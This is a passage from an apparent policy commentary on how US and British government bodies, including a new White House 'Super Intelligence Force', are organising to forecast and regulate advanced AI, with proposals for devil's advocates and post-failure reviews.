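On 4 October President Trump created a White House group called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, is an external participant. The reported topics don't include a forecast of what AI will be able to do, but the group will have to assume one to give advice on standards and regulation.

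Clayton also wants companies to report incidents and keep the government informed of new developments, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). That could give officials some of the private evidence that outside forecasters lack. But Trump has told the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. Officials who follow that instruction will find it harder to write a clear forecast of when AI will surpass people.

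Other official work covers parts of the question. The AI Workforce Research Hub, which the administration set up under its 2025 AI Action Plan, is supposed to prepare scenarios for different levels of AI's effect on work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test existing systems, which provides evidence for forecasts. The British government published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. The first edition had needed two updates within a year because AI capabilities were advancing faster than an annual report could follow.

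Langan Riekhof and Lin propose adding a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers and reviews of why officials did not act on warnings. Israel's experience in 2023 casts doubt on whether the devil's advocate would change many decisions. The reviews look more promising, because inquiries into the intelligence agencies alone would miss a failure like the one over Hormuz.

The Pentagon must send its committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, so if it makes long-range forecasts, another office will have to score them.
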